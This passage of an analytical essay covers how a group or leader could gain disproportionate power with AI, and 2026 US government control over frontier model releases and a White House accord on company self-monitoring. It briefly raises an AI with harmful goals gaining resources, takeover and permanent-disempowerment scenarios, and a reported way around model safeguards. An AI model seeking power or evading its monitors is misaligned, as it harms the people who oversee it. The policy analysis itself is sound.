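Even a group that doubled its resources every year would gain little in two years, but it would own nearly everything after twenty. Leads so far, such as the defenders' lead in Project Glasswing, have lasted months rather than years. If the group lost its advantage after six months, its share of all resources would grow from 1% to only about 1.2%.

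Policing shortens the advantage or removes it. If the police seized 30% of the fastest group's resources every year, the group would grow 40% a year instead of doubling, no faster than everyone else. Seizing 12.5% a year from the slower group would stop it from gaining on the rest. Retaliation has a similar effect, because a group with 1% of resources depends heavily on trade with the holders of the other 99%, who can refuse to buy from it, lend to it or let it use their networks.

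The growth rates in the example are also extreme, since real economies grow much more slowly. If the group grew at 5% a year and everyone else at 3%, the group would need about 239 years to reach half of the total. For a small group to take over through growth, AI would have to speed up the whole economy enormously and keep that group growing faster than everyone else for decades.

An actor with a larger starting share would reach half much sooner. Starting from 10%, it would take only 16 years at 60% growth, or 6 years at 100%. No criminal gang has resources on that scale, but a large country may. The police can't seize a country's assets each year, so the actors with the best chance of reaching half are also the hardest to restrain.

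### Malevolent people in high office

An actor can come to control much of the world without outgrowing the rest of it, because people often hand power to someone else. Christiano feared, in his replies to Dai, that people would give their resources to an AI system with harmful goals because it seemed like a good idea at the time. Voters, soldiers and shareholders can make the same mistake when they give power to a person.

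*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) focuses on four personality traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Everyone has these traits to some degree, and Althaus and Baumann use "malevolent" only for people with very high levels of at least some of them. A leader who isn't malevolent in this sense may still act ruthlessly out of fear or ideology.

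People with such traits may be overrepresented among leaders in business, politics and the armed forces. Narcissists and Machiavellians often crave power, and a willingness to deceive can help them get it. Althaus and Baumann's main examples of harmful leaders with these traits are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. They also suggest that personality matters as well as the system, citing rulers such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Juan Carlos I of Spain, who rose within autocratic systems but used their power more benignly.

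This evidence is weak, as Althaus and Baumann largely accept. Historians look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who killed millions, so some of the correlation may come from hindsight. Political instability or an extremist ideology might explain both the leader and the atrocities. Althaus and Baumann are only "somewhat confident" that malevolent leaders worsen broad dangers such as war and the loss of trust in institutions. *Risks from malevolent actors*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, only sometimes recommends working on the problem, because the organisation knows of fewer good opportunities there than in its top priorities.

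Early misuse of AI could help malevolent people gain power even if it made no criminals rich. According to Althaus and Baumann, instability makes it easier for such people to rise, and widespread resentment may too. A country that suffers repeated blackouts, bank failures and faked scandals might elect a leader who promises to stop them by any means. Applying this idea to AI is conjecture, and losses from AI-assisted fraud and hacking so far seem much too small to have that effect.

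If such a leader gained power, advanced AI could help him keep it. Past dictators eventually died, and their successors sometimes reversed their policies. Althaus and Baumann imagine a Stalin who would never have to hand over power because he had obedient AI and a computer copy of his mind. The technology for copying a mind doesn't exist, but a dictator wouldn't need it if machines kept enforcing his orders after his death.

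Althaus and Baumann would like a test for malevolence that candidates can't fool, perhaps using brain scans. But even an accurate test could flag mostly harmless people when the trait is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidates for office are dangerous, and a test detects 90% of them but also flags 5% of the others. It would flag 9 dangerous candidates and about 50 harmless ones, so roughly 85% of those flagged would be harmless. A government could also use the test to discredit its opponents, as Althaus and Baumann acknowledge. Elections, courts and the separation of powers limit dangerous leaders whether or not anyone has identified them.

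### Government control over the release of AI models

Fear of misuse has already changed who decides when Americans can use the strongest AI. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, has the director of the National Security Agency use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which AI systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners. The order describes the arrangement as voluntary and authorises no licensing requirement.

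Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used a different law to much greater effect. It sent Anthropic an export-control directive that barred every foreign national from using the company's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to switch both models off for all customers to be sure of complying.

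The directive gave no details of the danger. *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026), by the risk-analysis firm RANE, mentions reports that Amazon had shown officials a way around the safeguards, which raised fears that China could get access to Mythos 5. Anthropic replied that the technique consisted mainly of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. This is the company's own account, and the government hasn't published its evidence. Access was back by 1 July, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described a fragile truce between the two sides.

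OpenAI was more cautious, releasing GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company's view that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank.

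All this happened before the first known ARTEX attacks. Officials' belief that criminals might gain from the strongest models was enough to change who controlled them.

### The case for control as protection

A developer earns money by releasing a model, while other people bear much of the damage if it helps hackers. The government also knows about threats and weaknesses that a private company doesn't. A month of early access would let the NSA test a model against government systems and repair some of them before the model spread. The June order also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate. Project Glasswing mostly left out such organisations.

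Some critics of the administration accept that it needs this kind of power. While complying with the directive, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. The Center for American Progress concedes that the June action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argues that the order outlines a workable system but does too little, because developers can ignore it.

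But the protection doesn't last long. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once a model's parameters are public, export controls work only at particular chokepoints. By the end of August anyone could download GLM-5.3, and an American access programme doesn't cover the cheap Chinese models that ARTEX attackers mostly used. A few months' delay is still useful if defenders use it to make repairs, but withdrawing a model also takes it away from the hospitals and software companies that already use it.

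### The case that control concentrates power

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in May that vetting AI models before release would give the government enormous leverage over AI companies, because it could hold up their revenue. A company that expects to earn $500 million a month from a new model has good reason to accept almost any condition that costs less than the delay. The government might set conditions about safety at first and about political content later.

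The Center for American Progress gives two hypothetical examples of how a president could abuse the system. He could accept the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and reject its Democratic counterpart, or hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's in which his family had invested. The administration had, however, already punished Anthropic in the dispute over military use, and a contributor to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that the June directive continued that feud. The government lifted the restrictions within three weeks, which counts somewhat against this suspicion, since a government seeking revenge could have kept them in place.

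Secrecy makes such abuse hard to rule out. The administration reportedly completed its access framework in early August but didn't publish it. On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to do so in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). In mid-October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could still not establish which models it covered or whether companies could share those models with foreign governments. (Conner also wrote the think tank's article, so the two are not independent assessments.)

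An analysis at Just Security argued that the president couldn't lawfully impose a permit system on AI developers without a statute authorising it, and that the courts would quickly stop him if he tried. But a statute already authorises export controls. By using them once, the administration showed every developer what might happen to a company that declined to cooperate, without having to create a permit system. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from FAI, a think tank on the political right, concluded by the end of June that the voluntary programme had become involuntary in practice. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* similarly describes case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

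Both cases are partly right, because the government needs some way to stop a dangerous release, but the system it built in 2026 gives outsiders almost no way to tell protection from favouritism. The Center for American Progress proposes that Congress allow temporary restrictions but require the government to disclose them and let companies challenge them in court. Congress might also reserve the right to overrule restrictions itself. These conditions would reduce security only slightly, since a judge can examine classified evidence in private.

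### The September accord

In September the administration let the companies keep more control. On the 29th, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection that each company should have. The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and for attempts to enter other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it independently, and a board committee oversees everything and makes sure problems get fixed.

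The accord covers training as well as release, so it reaches models that a company keeps for internal use. It could also help careful companies, which would lose less by taking precautions if their competitors had to take them too. But it creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Each company hires its own auditor, who may hesitate to offend a client, and the public has no promise of seeing the results.

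The companies have since agreed to deadlines of 31 December for the internal team and the auditor, and 31 January 2027 for minimum standards, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post. The board committees "will aim to" meet by the January date to review compliance. If the standards turn out to be weak, a company could meet every deadline and still learn little about its models.

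The access framework lets officials influence who gets a new model, and the accord leaves companies to supervise themselves. Neither gives legislatures, courts or the public much power. This could have long-term effects even if criminals never gain a lasting advantage, because hackers' tools become outdated within months, while governments seldom give up a new power that quickly. Officials also gain another reason to keep that power each time a more capable model appears.

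Greater control is still far from permanent control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses "permanent disempowerment" only for cases where people have lost every realistic way to regain their influence. Americans can still elect another president, Congress can write rules for restricting models, and companies can sue, as Anthropic did over its military blacklisting. But a company that gives in privately to keep its release date is unlikely to sue, and judges and legislators can't correct a decision they don't know about.
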